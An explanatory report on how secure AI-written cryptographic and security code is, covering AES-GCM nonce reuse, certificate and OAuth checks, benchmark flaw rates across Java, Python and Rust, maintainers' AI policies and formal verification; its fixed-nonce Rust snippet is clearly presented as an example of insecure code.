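# Security quality of cryptographic and safety code written with AI assistants

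## What cryptographic and security code has to guarantee

Cryptographic code keeps a program's data secret from outsiders and detects tampering. Other security code logs users in, controls what each user may do, and checks that the program is connected to the right server. AI systems now write a good deal of this code, often for people who could not write it themselves. The code's security quality is how well it provides these protections. Running the program is a poor test of that, because code can appear to work correctly and still protect nothing.

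An AI assistant suggests or writes code when someone asks for it. An agent also edits files, runs tests and revises its own work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and treated assistants and agents as separate technologies. Both made programmers more productive, but agents also created a bottleneck at code review, where a colleague reads a change before accepting it. Reviews took longer and more of the changes needed revision.

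On GitHub, a code-hosting site, more than 40% of the pull requests in September 2026 began with an AI agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program and can be any size, so these figures don't measure the share of all code that agents draft.

### A program that passes its tests

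A small program might encrypt a clinic's patient notes before storing them in a database. It keeps one secret key and uses AES-256-GCM, which Preuß Mattsson, in *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)*, calls the most widely used algorithm of its type in the world. AES is a cipher that scrambles data using a key, here 256 bits long, and GCM is a method of applying AES to whole messages. Together they provide authenticated encryption, which hides a message and reveals any tampering with it. The algorithm produces the scrambled text, called ciphertext, and a short tag that depends on the ciphertext and the key. On decryption, the program recomputes the tag and refuses to return the message if the two tags differ.

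GCM also needs a nonce, a value that the program must never use twice with the same key. The nonce is normally twelve bytes long, and the program stores it next to the ciphertext because decryption needs it too.

In the programming language Rust, with the aes-gcm library, the safe pattern takes a few lines:

```rust
let cipher = Aes256Gcm::new(&key);     // one random secret key

// for every message:
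let nonce = Nonce::generate();         // twelve fresh random bytes
let sealed = cipher.encrypt(&nonce, message)?;
let opened = cipher.decrypt(&nonce, sealed.as_ref())?;
assert_eq!(opened, message);           // the round-trip test
```

Now suppose that the clinic's program has a different line where it makes the nonce:

```rust
let nonce = Nonce::from([0u8; 12]);    // the same twelve bytes every time
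```

Both versions run, and both pass the round-trip test, which encrypts a message, decrypts it and compares the result with the original. *RFC 5116* (McGrew, 2008), the internet standard for authenticated encryption, recommends this test for encryption that uses random values, alongside a direct test of decryption. The test shows that decryption undoes encryption, which is true for any nonce as long as both steps use the same one.

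With a fixed nonce, the clinic loses both the confidentiality and the tamper detection it wanted from the algorithm. As McGrew explains, an outsider who holds two different notes encrypted with the same key and nonce can work out, bit by bit, where the two differ, which may reveal much of what they contain. The repetition also undermines tamper detection for everything encrypted under that key, including notes with a unique nonce. Somebody with access to the database could then change a dose, and the program would accept the altered note as genuine. The US standards institute, NIST, defined GCM in *SP 800-38D* (2007), which calls the uniqueness rule "almost as important as the secrecy of the key".

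The rule applies to the pair of key and nonce, so a constant nonce would do no harm if the clinic's program made a new key for every note. To judge whether the line is safe, a reviewer also has to know where the key comes from and how long the program keeps it.

Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, is stricter than most. It checks the length of the key and the nonce but not that the nonce is unique, as Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) point out in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, a study of 240 AI-written programs for this kind of task. Uniqueness depends on every message the program will ever encrypt under that key, so the programmer has to ensure it. Even the length check has a gap, because the Docs.rs documentation for *aes-gcm 0.10.3*, the library version the study specified, shows one way of making a key where a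 wrong length is detected only when the program runs, and stops it.

### Why more tests do not settle it

A better test would catch this program by encrypting the same note twice and comparing the ciphertexts, which are identical if the nonce is not changing. But if the programmer replaces the constant with a counter that starts from zero whenever the program starts, the program passes this test and still repeats its nonces after the first restart. Two servers that share a key and each count from zero also repeat each other's nonces. NIST requires that a power cut must not cause a repeat, and McGrew warns about virtual machines, simulated computers that an operator can roll back to an earlier state, including the counter. A tester cannot reproduce any of these events by choosing inputs to the encryption function.

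The safe version also has a limit. If a program encrypts *q* messages under one key with random 96-bit nonces, the chance that a nonce repeats is roughly *q*²/2⁹⁷. NIST requires this chance to be at most 2⁻³², about one in four billion, so it caps such a program at 2³² messages per key. At the cap, the chance is roughly 2⁻³³, just within the requirement. About four billion messages per key is plenty for a clinic but may be too few for a large online service, even if both run the same code.

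Code that works on every tested input may still be insecure. A test shows only what the code does on the inputs somebody chose, while a security guarantee, such as that nobody without the key can read or alter a message, must hold against everything an attacker may try. A machine-checked proof can cover all cases at once, but only relative to a specification, the precise statement of what the code must do.

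In *CIPHER*, Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a set of test tasks for AI-written Python code around this difference. For each of 150 tasks, they prepared a secure reference program and a second version that does the same job but contains a chosen flaw, introduced by the smallest possible edit. They also argue against the usual way of scoring AI-written code for this purpose. Programming benchmarks often count a success if at least one of several attempts passes the tests, on the assumption that the programmer can pick out the one that works. With cryptographic code, the programmer often cannot tell which attempt is safe, and an attacker needs only a single flaw. Their argument seems right for code that goes into use without expert review, but the usual scoring is easier to defend where an expert chooses among the attempts.

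### Algorithm, implementation or misuse

Encryption can be insecure because of a flaw in the algorithm, in the library that implements it, or in the program that calls the library. The outward result may be the same, but each flaw needs a different repair.

A flawed algorithm gives too little protection however carefully people program it, so it has to be replaced with another one. Examples include MD5 and SHA-1, which are hash functions that reduce data of any length to a short fingerprint. Manolov and colleagues list both among the outdated methods that a secure program should not use for detecting changes.

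A flawed implementation is a faulty program for a sound algorithm. Caudill (2016), in *Ruby + GCM Nonce Reuse*, describes one in Ruby's encryption library. If a programmer set the nonce before the key, the library used a nonce of all zeros and gave no warning. A programmer could generate a fresh random value for every message, as the rules require, and still encrypt every message with the same nonce, as the clinic's program did. The natural place to fix this flaw is the library, where one correction helps everyone who uses it.

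API misuse means calling a sound security library in a way that loses its protection. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions that a library offers to other programs. The clinic's program is an example, because the fault is in the one line that the clinic's programmer, or the programmer's AI assistant, wrote. The algorithm is sound if the caller keeps to its conditions, and the security firm NCC Group audited the Rust library with no significant findings, according to RustCrypto's *Crate aes_gcm*.

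People made these mistakes long before AI did. Elsayed and colleagues cite an earlier study of recorded cryptographic failures that found misuse by applications to be the main cause, and another that found at least one misuse in 88% of 11,748 Android applications. Some of the bad examples came from the libraries themselves. An older version of the Rust documentation, Docs.rs' *Crate aes_gcm*, includes a sample program with a hard-coded key and nonce, with a comment that the nonce should be unique for each message. The sample runs and successfully decrypts the message it encrypted. One of the flawed AI-written programs in Elsayed and colleagues' study contains exactly the same key, although it uses a sibling library for a different cipher. The study does not trace where the text came from, but an obvious explanation would be that the model had learned from published samples. The current documentation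 generates both values at random.

An algorithm that fails so badly after one slip may be partly to blame. *RFC 8452* (Gueron, Langley and Lindell, 2019) specifies an alternative, AES-GCM-SIV. If a program repeats a nonce with it, an outsider learns only whether the two messages were the same. AES-GCM-SIV needs a second pass over the data, and the RFC's measurements suggest that it encrypts at about two-thirds of the speed of ordinary AES-GCM. That would hardly matter for a clinic's notes. The choice of algorithm can therefore make a later mistake much less harmful, but somebody has to know enough to make that choice.

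### The other duties

**Random keys.** A key protects data only if an attacker cannot guess or find it. It should come from a random number generator designed for cryptography. The ordinary generators in programming languages are fine for games and simulations, but their output can be predictable. The programmer also should not write the key into the source code, because anyone with a copy of the code can read it.

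**Keys from passwords.** People choose passwords that are short and easy to guess, so a password used directly as a key is a bad one. A key derivation function turns a password into a key and is deliberately slow. Someone who types the right password once barely notices the delay, but it adds up for someone who tries millions. Login systems protect stored passwords in a similar way. They run each password through a slow function together with a salt, a random value for each user, and store the output instead of the password. The salt ensures that two people with the same password do not get the same stored entry.

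**Certificate and hostname checks.** When a program connects to a server, the server presents a certificate, a signed statement that ties its name to a cryptographic key. The certificate check confirms that an organisation the program trusts signed the certificate. The hostname check confirms that the certificate is for the server the program meant to reach, since a genuine certificate could belong to a different server. Without both checks, an impostor can sit between the program and the server and read or change the data they exchange. People switch the checks off because doing so often makes an error message go away. Manolov and colleagues give a request to disable validation "for compatibility" as an example of a plausible but harmful instruction. With the checks off, the program still connects to the right server, so a test will reveal the problem only if it includes an impostor.

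**Login and permission.** Many websites let people sign in with an account they hold elsewhere. These sites usually use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act on a user's account at another service, with the user's permission, without getting the password. The application sends the user's browser to the service, the user approves, and the service sends the browser back with a short-lived code. The application then exchanges the code for a token that gives it access to the account.

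Two safeguards protect this exchange. The state parameter is a random value that the application attaches to the outgoing request and checks when the browser returns. It ties the response to the browser session that made the request. Without it, an attacker may be able to connect a victim's session to the wrong account. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) protects the authorization code. The application generates a one-time secret, sends a hash of it with the initial request, and must present the secret when it redeems the code, so an attacker who has only the code cannot use it. Sign-in still works normally for legitimate users if the programmer omits both safeguards.

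A successful login establishes who the user is. The program must still check on every request whether this user may see this record or take this action. In the clinic's case, a test in which patients open their own files will pass even if the program would also show them everyone else's.

### How researchers find and name the flaws

Since running the code shows so little, many studies use a static analyser, a program that looks for flaws in code without running it. Safe Rust code often creates a nonce as twelve zero bytes and fills it with random bytes on the next line. The first line alone looks like the clinic's mistake, so the analyser has to follow the value from one line to the next, which is harder than searching for suspicious lines. CodeQL, a widely used general-purpose analyser, raised two false alarms of this kind when Elsayed and colleagues ran it.

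To compare results, researchers usually sort flaws by their number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of weakness types maintained by the non-profit organisation MITRE. A separate list, CVE, records individual flaws in particular products. Elsayed and colleagues put a key written into the source code under CWE-798 and a reused nonce under CWE-329. The second choice is debatable, because CWE-323 covers reusing a pair of nonce and key, while CWE-329 was written for a different mode of encryption. Researchers can therefore file the same mistake under different numbers, so comparing totals between studies requires first checking what each study counted.

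## Three views of AI-written security code

People on every side of this debate accept that security code can fail without anyone noticing, as the clinic's encryption did, but they disagree about what to do. Some want an expert to write the code, or at least to read every line. Others reply that people write security code badly on their own, and that a supervised assistant does no worse and gets more done. A newer group expects machines to check the code, using AI reviewers and proofs. Several of the people quoted below work for companies that sell login software, audits or AI models, so their employers may profit when they recommend one.

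### The case for an expert's hand

The case for caution begins with the risk that people will trust code because it looks professional. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues watched 47 people, mostly students, work on security-related tasks with or without an early AI assistant. One participant couldn't remember what form a key had to take but decided "I'll trust my AI for now". Another trusted the assistant because "it used library functions". A third was weak in JavaScript and assumed the assistant knew more. None of these is a reason to think the code is secure, since a program can misuse a sound library.

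The failure also gives no visible sign. One participant in the trial asked for a function that signs messages, which lets a recipient confirm who sent them. The code would not run at first because it never loaded the library it needed. The participant used the error message to fix this, wrote tests that passed, and handed in an insecure answer. By ordinary programming standards, the participant was not careless. Perry and colleagues worry that assistants shift the work from writing code to testing it, which puts people who do not know how to test for security at a disadvantage. They warn of a "false sense of security" among inexperienced users.

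When Manolov and colleagues told models to avoid a particular flaw, the models often avoided it but left others in place. A program might stop using a fixed nonce, for example, and still have no way to detect tampering. The researchers tentatively suggest that models satisfy the stated requirement without enforcing the properties that the whole program needs, though they have not tested this systematically. If this is right, careful instructions protect people only from the mistakes they can already name. The researchers advise requiring expert review of security-critical code, however good the prompt was. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that successful compilation, the choice of model and a clean report from a general-purpose analyser are all inadequate signs that cryptographic code is secure.

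In *When the Vibes Are Off*, Kemper (2025), a lawyer who studies security regulation, applies the argument to vibe coding, which means building software entirely by prompting AI agents, without reading the code. Kemper points out that people who never look at the code cannot assess it. They cannot rely on the technical documentation and risk assessment either, because an agent can write these too, and they may look right to a customer or regulator without describing what the program does. Kemper thinks that only manual review can make software secure, because automated tests look for known problems and may miss complex or new ones. But that judgement dates from September 2025 and ends with a "yet", so it partly reflects the tools of the time.

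### The comparison with unaided programmers

A flaw rate means little without something to compare it with. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) made this objection in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, responding to an earlier finding that Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, wrote vulnerable code about 40% of the time. They compared that figure with an industry report that found at least one vulnerability in 81% of 2,049 codebases. The two percentages are not directly comparable, since a codebase is a whole project and the Copilot samples were short. But anyone deciding whether to adopt an assistant needs to know what the programmers would have written without it.

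To compare Copilot with human developers, the researchers found places in real C and C++ projects where a person had introduced a vulnerability. They deleted the faulty lines and everything after them in the file, then had Copilot continue from there. Copilot reproduced the vulnerability in about a third of some 150 cases and wrote the project's eventual fix in about a quarter. The researchers concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers.

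That conclusion is too generous. The study tested Copilot only in places where a person had already written flawed code, so Copilot could not have scored worse than the humans. A fair comparison would include places where the human wrote safe code. In roughly two-fifths of the cases, Copilot's code matched neither the flaw nor the fix, so it is unclear whether that code was safe.

A trial with people avoids the first of these problems. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2023), 25 participants each solved one problem with Copilot and another without it. The solutions written with Copilot were more secure on the harder problem and no different on the easier one. Both studies covered general programming flaws, not cryptography, so they are better evidence for requiring a baseline than for any particular conclusion about encryption code.

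The best-known case in security code itself comes from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which published a library for the sign-in standard OAuth. Anthropic's model Claude had written most of it. Kenton Varda, the engineer who began the project, explained its origins in the library's introductory notes, which gregorywegory quoted on the discussion site Hacker News. Varda had thought language models could not understand code and expected to laugh at the result. He found the first output imperfect but surprisingly good, and when he told the model to fix something, it did.

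Varda insists that nobody vibe coded the library. Security experts who already knew the relevant standards checked every line against them. The claim is therefore only about what experts can do with an assistant, and is no reassurance to someone who could not have done that checking.

The maintainers of Krypteia, a cryptographic library that a language model wrote under a cryptographer's direction, divide the work in a similar way. The human decides on the architecture, the validation strategy and the threat model (a description of the attackers the code must withstand). The model writes the code, or "owns the keystrokes". The project's guide for contributors lists possible failures, including calls to functions that don't exist and "plausibly-wrong cryptographic intuitions". A compiler will usually catch the calls to missing functions, but it takes a cryptographer to catch the mistaken intuitions.

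Supporters of supervised assistants also point to speed. The founder of Ory, a critic, concedes in the company's *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto* that building the outline of such software now takes days. The time saved could improve security if a team would otherwise have postponed the work or left it out.

Ory's founder nevertheless thinks the Cloudflare project was a mistake. The founder's post reports design flaws in the library even though its reviewers were, in the founder's opinion, among the best in the industry. The founder attributes this partly to the burden on reviewers, who have to form a detailed picture of the code and then do so again when the next prompt changes much of it. Ory sells competing login and OAuth products, and the founder steers readers towards established alternatives, but the point about reviewers would apply to any code that changes so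 quickly. Varda and Ory both want experts involved. They disagree about whether an expert can understand code as well by reviewing it as by writing it. Flaws in one library cannot settle that, because nobody knows how many the same engineers would have left in a version written by hand.

### What maintainers allow

The maintainers of shared software projects have to turn these arguments into rules, because they decide which changes to accept. In June 2026, OpenSSL, which produces one of the most widely used encryption libraries, announced a policy that lets contributors use AI if they declare it and sign an updated licence agreement (OpenSSL, 2026). OpenSSL also requires a person to have read, understood and tested everything they submit. It warns that AI tools can produce "plausible-looking but incorrect, insecure, or inefficient code" and holds all code to the same standard, however the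 contributor wrote it.

In the announcement, OpenSSL also explains why it acted when it did. Veteran developers had avoided early AI tools because the tools made so many errors, but OpenSSL says they have improved dramatically in the last year and credits AI models with finding many of the vulnerabilities it had recently fixed. The project also had a legal reason to act, because its old agreement assumed that contributors had written their code themselves and could license it, while most countries' copyright law does not protect work that a machine produced alone.

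Other projects draw the line closer to the code:

- KeePassXC, a password manager, uses AI to review changes and draft small ones but keeps it away from cryptography and other security-critical parts, according to Linuxiac's *KeePassXC Clarifies AI Policy*.
- NLnet Labs' *LLM POLICY* (2026) requires a human author for all code and documentation. The organisation, which develops software for the internet's naming system, still accepts vulnerability reports that people prepared with a language model, provided they verify the problem and disclose the model's role. Such a report may even include a generated fix, to help locate the fault.
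- The Rust Project, which maintains the Rust language, allows contributors to use models to analyse, check and review, "But not to create", apart from some room for experiments. Linuxiac's *Rust Adopts Official Policy for AI-Generated Contributions* adds that the project strongly discourages generated changes to soundness-critical code, on which the language's safety promises depend, even from people with the relevant expertise.

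GnuPG, a long-established program for encrypting and signing email and files, had not settled its approach to LLMs when Robert Hansen opened a discussion in March titled *What do LLMs mean for GnuPG?* (Hansen, 2026). Hansen is well known in the GnuPG community but is not one of its developers, and was speaking personally. Hansen opposes letting a model write "even one line of code in GnuPG", but expects models to bring real gains if people use them wisely.

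Both opinions came from one experiment. Hansen asked Claude to rewrite an old password generator in Rust. Claude wrote its own random number generator, of a type unsuitable for cryptography, even though well-known secure ones were available. Hansen then asked Claude to review a hand-written version of the same tool, and it found many bugs, including a clean-up step that would never run if the program crashed at the wrong moment. The comparison is not quite fair, because the review request asked about security in detail, while the request for a program mentioned only modernisation. But the cautious side's point is that a user who did not know better might well have asked for the program in the same way.

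Many of these rules treat reviewing code with AI as safer than writing it with AI. That seems sensible, because a mistaken bug report takes up some of a maintainer's time, while a mistaken line of code may reach every user. But maintainers' time is also scarce. The digital rights group EFF now requires contributors to understand what they submit, partly because generated code is "exhausting to review", especially for small teams. Chen and Stratton found a similar bottleneck in the firms they studied. Some bans are also unrelated to security. GNU Binutils, a set of tools for building programs, refuses generated changes because their copyright status is unclear. The number of bans is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous maintainers think the code is.

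### Leaving the checking to machines

If people cannot reliably judge security code, perhaps they should rely on proofs instead. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a report on joint work with the company Theorem, argues that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the standard defences no longer suffice and programmers need proof that their code is free of bugs. Until recently such proofs took experts years, but Claude has now proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* similarly argues that once AI can do the hardest part of a proof, security could rest on proofs instead of a race to patch each new flaw, and people without specialist training could use the method.

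In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) gives the economic version of the argument. He cites seL4, an operating system core of 8,700 lines whose proof took 20 person-years. At that price, most software costs less to leave buggy than to prove correct, especially since users bear much of the cost of the bugs. Cheap AI-written proofs would reverse the calculation. Made-up steps in a model's proof do little harm, because a small, trusted program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Kemper, writing within three months of him, takes nearly the opposite position.

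AI review gives weaker assurance than a proof but is easier to apply to existing code. In *AI meets Cryptography*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe how the security firm zkSecurity ran its AI auditor on open-source cryptographic projects, including an experimental library from Cloudflare. The firm confirmed bugs in three of the projects, which have since fixed them all. Because these were specialist projects, the bugs weaken the assumption that expertise is enough to make code secure.

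The commercial interests are strongest in this group. Anthropic sells Claude, Galois sells verification work, and zkSecurity offers its auditor to customers. The maintainers' experience is a useful check, because OpenSSL had to fix vulnerabilities found by AI and does not sell an AI auditor. Proofs also offer some protection, because anyone with the files can rerun the checker, though this does not show whether the company chose the right thing to prove.

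Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, make the same point in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude translate a software toolkit into formal mathematics and obtained 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs. They welcome the bug-finding but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct, since a proof covers only its own model and specification. Kleppmann agrees that specifications still need expertise. He imagines AI translating between specifications and ordinary language, and considers the risk of losing subtleties in translation manageable.

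It may be less manageable for a non-expert. The clinic's programmer did not know to ask for a unique nonce and would not notice if a specification left that requirement out. An expert could write one specification for many programs, which would spread scarce knowledge much further than reviewing each program line by line. But someone would still have to judge whether the specification suited the clinic.

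### The disputed questions

The views lead to different expectations about four things researchers can measure, and the choice of baseline affects all of them. An assistant might do worse than a cryptographer, about as well as an ordinary programmer and much better than nothing, and each comparison suits a different decision. The user also matters, since the strongest example of supervised use involved specialists, while the strongest warnings concern people who could not have supervised the assistant.

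| Question | Those who want an expert's hand expect | Those who compare with unaided people expect | Those who rely on machine checking expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often is the code flawed, and against what baseline? | Often, and more often than when the same people work alone | Often, but no more than when people work alone | Often, whoever writes it, so the flaws left after checking matter most |
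| Are newer models and better instructions helping? | Only partly, because they remove the mistakes that somebody names and leave others | Yes, enough to have changed some experts' minds | Yes, but attackers have the same models, so fewer flaws may not be enough |
| Can users tell whether the code is secure? | Non-experts cannot, and fluent code makes them overconfident | Experts can if they review it closely | Not reliably, even if they are experts |
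| Can tools tell for them? | Only for familiar mistakes, with a person to judge the context | Well enough to help a reviewer | Increasingly, and a proof could replace review if the specification is right |

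## How often AI-written cryptographic code is flawed

Researchers measure how often AI-written cryptographic code is flawed by asking models for many small programs and counting those that contain a known mistake. In four such studies, covering Java, Python and Rust, the share of flawed programs ranged from about a third to nine-tenths. Some of this variation reflects differences between models, but much of it comes from what the researchers asked for and what they counted.

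The misuse rate and the working-and-secure rate are easy to confuse. The misuse rate is the share of analysed programs that contain at least one API misuse. It usually excludes failed attempts, because researchers usually analyse only programs that compile. The working-and-secure rate is the share of all attempts that both do the task and show none of the flaws tested for. In practice, researchers counted a program as doing the task if it compiled and, in the Java studies, used the right library. They did not check that it behaved as requested.

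### The same Java tasks in 2023 and 2026

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*, gave 48 programming tasks to GPT-4, then the newest model behind ChatGPT. The tasks covered sixteen security functions, such as signing a message or deriving a key from a password, with three for each. The prompts described the job without giving hints about security, because the researchers wanted to see what an ordinary developer would get. GPT-4 answered each prompt 30 times in September 2023.

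Of the 1,440 answers, 1,057 contained a valid program. The researchers excluded 111 of these, mostly because they used the wrong library or an outdated one. Of the remaining 946 programs, 68.3% contained at least one API misuse. The other 300 had no known flaw, so about 21% of the 1,440 answers were working and secure.

Flaw rates varied widely between tasks. Only 3 of 87 programs for generating random numbers had a flaw, but all 59 programs for storing keys contained the password that was supposed to protect the keys, and all 76 programs for opening a secure connection left out the hostname check. The flaws are partly due to Java's own library. If a programmer asks for AES without specifying how to apply it to whole messages, the library defaults to ECB, a method that turns identical blocks of data into identical ciphertext and so reveals patterns in the data. GPT-4 used ECB in 86 of its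 89 programs for ordinary encryption.

Mousavi and colleagues scored only the code, not the explanations that came with it. In some answers, GPT-4 wrote code with the outdated hash function MD5 but recommended a better one in the text below. The researchers argue that many developers copy the code and skip the advice, which seems likely. Their figure therefore applies to people who just paste the code, and a careful reader might have done somewhat better.

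Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, reused the tasks for twelve of the sixteen functions, leaving out Google sign-in, fingerprints and device checks. Each function had three wordings, and each model answered each wording 30 times, which makes 1,080 attempts per setting. Most of the settings added security instructions or reference material to the request. With plain requests, the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the newest model in any of the four studies, work out like this:

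- 1,019 of the 1,080 attempts produced a valid program, one that compiled and used the required library (94.4%).
- 373 of those 1,019 programs misused it, a misuse rate of 36.6%.
- The other 646 programs had no detected misuse, and 646 out of 1,080 attempts gives a working-and-secure rate of 59.8%.

Llama 3.3, an older 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, did worse. It wrote 973 valid programs and misused the library in 569 of them, or 58.5%, which leaves a working-and-secure rate of 37.4%. For GPT-4's 2023 results on the same twelve functions, the task-by-task counts that Mousavi and colleagues published add up to 580 flawed programs out of 880, or 66%, and a working-and-secure rate of 28%.

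GPT-5.5 made no detected mistakes in digital signatures, random number generation or asymmetric encryption, which uses one key to encrypt and a different one to decrypt. In the other nine functions, about half of its valid programs contained a misuse. Lu and colleagues identify key derivation, key storage and secure connections as the main remaining risks. Llama also made no detected mistakes in signatures or asymmetric encryption, but every valid program it wrote for key derivation or secure connections was flawed.

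The difference seems to depend on how many decisions a task leaves open. Deriving a key from a password requires a random salt, a slow function and a password that is not stored in the code, and a secure connection requires two separate checks. None of these requirements are in the request, and a program that omits them all still compiles. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models have learned these libraries well enough but do not reliably fill in requirements that nobody stated.

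Signatures involve fewer such choices, at least as this benchmark grades them. The only flaw Mousavi and colleagues found in GPT-4's signature and asymmetric encryption programs was a key that was too short, and the newer models use longer keys. Lu and colleagues looked for thirteen kinds of misuse, but none concerns padding, the way a program fills out a message before encrypting it with RSA, a common asymmetric algorithm. Some older padding methods have known weaknesses. A clean result therefore means only that the programs avoided the listed mistakes, which is a fairly weak test for these tasks.

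Of the 61 invalid programs from GPT-5.5, 60 came from hostname verification and certificate validation, based on the percentages that Lu and colleagues give for each task. The model had trouble even writing code for those checks that compiled.

### Python and Rust

Manolov and colleagues tested seven models on the 150 Python tasks in their CIPHER benchmark. They worded each task in three ways: plainly, with a harmful suggestion, and with explicit security requirements. Each model answered each wording five times, which produced 2,250 programs per model and 15,750 in all. OpenAI's GPT-4o then checked each program for 58 types of flaw.

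With all three wordings combined, the judge flagged between 56% and 89% of programs, depending on the model. For plain requests alone, the range was 53.7% to 90.2%, and the average over all seven models was 74.2%. The wording changed the overall rate by only a few percentage points. Among the flaw types that the researchers break down, the most common was encryption without tamper detection, which accounted for about a quarter of all the flaws the judge reported. The researchers did not score whether the code worked, so there is no figure for how many programs were both working and secure.

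Elsayed and colleagues set a narrower task, asking three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder) to encrypt and decrypt a message in Rust with one of two authenticated ciphers, AES-256-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305. They used four wordings and collected ten programs for each combination, 240 in total. Only 56 programs (23.3%) compiled. Plain requests had the highest compilation rate, at 21 of 60. The researchers' own static analyser flagged 32 of the 56 compiled programs (57%), so 24 programs, or one in ten of the 240, both compiled and passed.

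Most of the failures came from code that did not match the library. In 41% of the programs that did not compile, the model had called a function that did not exist in the version the researchers specified. One example is `Nonce::generate()`, which makes the nonce in the safe version of the clinic's program. Newer releases of the library provide it, but the release used in the study did not. Such mistakes are fairly harmless, because the compiler reports them at once and the program cannot run until someone fixes them.

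The 32 flagged programs that make up the 57% all stopped abruptly if encryption or decryption failed. Someone able to send such a program damaged data could crash it, which matters for a public service, but the crash does not reveal a message or let a forged one through. The analyser found only two critical flaws among the 56 programs, a reused nonce and a key written into the source code. Counting only critical flaws lowers the rate from 57% to under 4% and raises the share of all 240 programs that both compiled and had no counted flaw from 10% to 22.5%.

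Even these percentages look more exact than they are. The researchers set each model's temperature to zero, which tends to make a model give nearly the same answer every time. They tried each combination of cipher and wording ten times, and all 20 of DeepSeek Coder's compiled programs came from two of its eight combinations. The study is therefore closer to a test of 24 combinations than of 240 independent programs. Two critical flaws are too few to support a general rate for AI-written Rust.

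### Why the rates differ

| Study | Language and models | Requests | Programs flagged | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mousavi and colleagues | Java, GPT-4 | Plain, 48 tasks | 68.3% of 946 | 21% of 1,440 attempts |
| Lu and colleagues | Java, GPT-5.5 | Plain, 36 tasks | 36.6% of 1,019 | 59.8% of 1,080 attempts |
| Lu and colleagues | Java, Llama 3.3 70B | Plain, 36 tasks | 58.5% of 973 | 37.4% of 1,080 attempts |
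| Manolov and colleagues | Python, seven models | Plain, 150 tasks | 53.7% to 90.2%, by model | Not measured |
| Elsayed and colleagues | Rust, three models | Four wordings, two ciphers | 57% of 56 | 10% of 240 attempts |

As the two right-hand columns show, a lower misuse rate can accompany a lower working-and-secure rate. Elsayed and colleagues found a lower misuse rate than the one for GPT-4 in Java, but their working-and-secure rate is only half as high because Rust's compiler rejected most of the programs before anyone checked their security. The working-and-secure rate matters more to a programmer deciding whether an assistant saves time, because it reflects all the failed attempts. The misuse rate is more worrying for a non-expert who can't judge a security guarantee from the code, because they see an error when a program doesn't compile but get no warning when one that runs uses a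 guessable key.

The choice of tasks also has a large effect on the measured misuse rate. GPT-5.5's rate of 36.6% is an average over three functions with no detected misuse and nine in which about half the valid programs failed. The rate would have been zero if the benchmark had covered only signatures and random numbers, and much higher if it had covered only key storage and secure connections. None of the researchers chose tasks in proportion to how often people request them, so no average here estimates how much of the cryptographic code now in use is flawed.

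The studies also checked for different numbers of flaws, and a longer list gives each program more chances to fail. Lu and colleagues looked for 13 kinds of misuse, Elsayed and colleagues' analyser applied nine rules, and Manolov and colleagues' judge chose from 58 types. Some of the 58 are serious, such as accepting any certificate. Others are closer to design advice, for example that a program should be able to switch to another signature algorithm later.

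At the other extreme, the security company Veracode found in its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* that the models it tested passed its cryptography test about 86% of the time. But the test checked only whether a program avoided broken or risky algorithms. The clinic's program from earlier would pass despite its fixed nonce, because AES-256-GCM is a sound algorithm.

Manolov and colleagues' results agree with Veracode's on this point. Their judge reported the outdated hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 only 206 times in 15,750 programs, compared with more than 4,300 reports of encryption without tamper detection. Models have mostly learned which algorithms to avoid, but they are less reliable at getting the rest of the cryptographic code right, including tamper detection.

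A model can score well on each duty and still score poorly overall. Suppose a task involves five duties and a model gets each one right 86% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, it would get all five right in about 47% of its programs (0.86⁵). Real mistakes are not independent, and the five duties are an invented example, but the calculation helps explain how Veracode's 86% can be compatible with the much lower scores in the other studies.

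### What the counts can and cannot show

The strangest result in these studies is CIPHER's ranking of seven models. The safest was Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a small model from 2024, and the least safe was Anthropic's much larger and newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. The small model may really be better at avoiding flaws, but the breakdown by type of flaw suggests another explanation.

| Flaw the judge reported | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
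|---|---|---|
| Encryption without tamper detection | 615 | 627 |
| Outdated hash function | 45 | 20 |
| Key written into the code | 88 | 266 |
| Key stored without protection | 60 | 247 |
| Weak derivation of a key | 37 | 229 |
| Predictable salt or nonce | 26 | 172 |

The two models were almost level on tamper detection, and the small one used outdated hash functions more often. Claude's higher total came largely from mistakes in handling keys, salts and passwords. A program that derives, stores and reloads a key can go wrong in more places than one that only encrypts data with a key from elsewhere, so the small model may have ranked first because its programs did less. To find out, researchers would have to compare what the programs contained and test whether they worked.

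The judge's instructions could also distort the count. Manolov and colleagues meant to excuse a program for omitting a security step if the request had assigned that step to another part of the system. GPT-4o could not apply this exception because it was given only the code, not the request, and the researchers also told it to flag missing authentication. Some of the programs it marked as lacking tamper detection may therefore have been adequate for their task.

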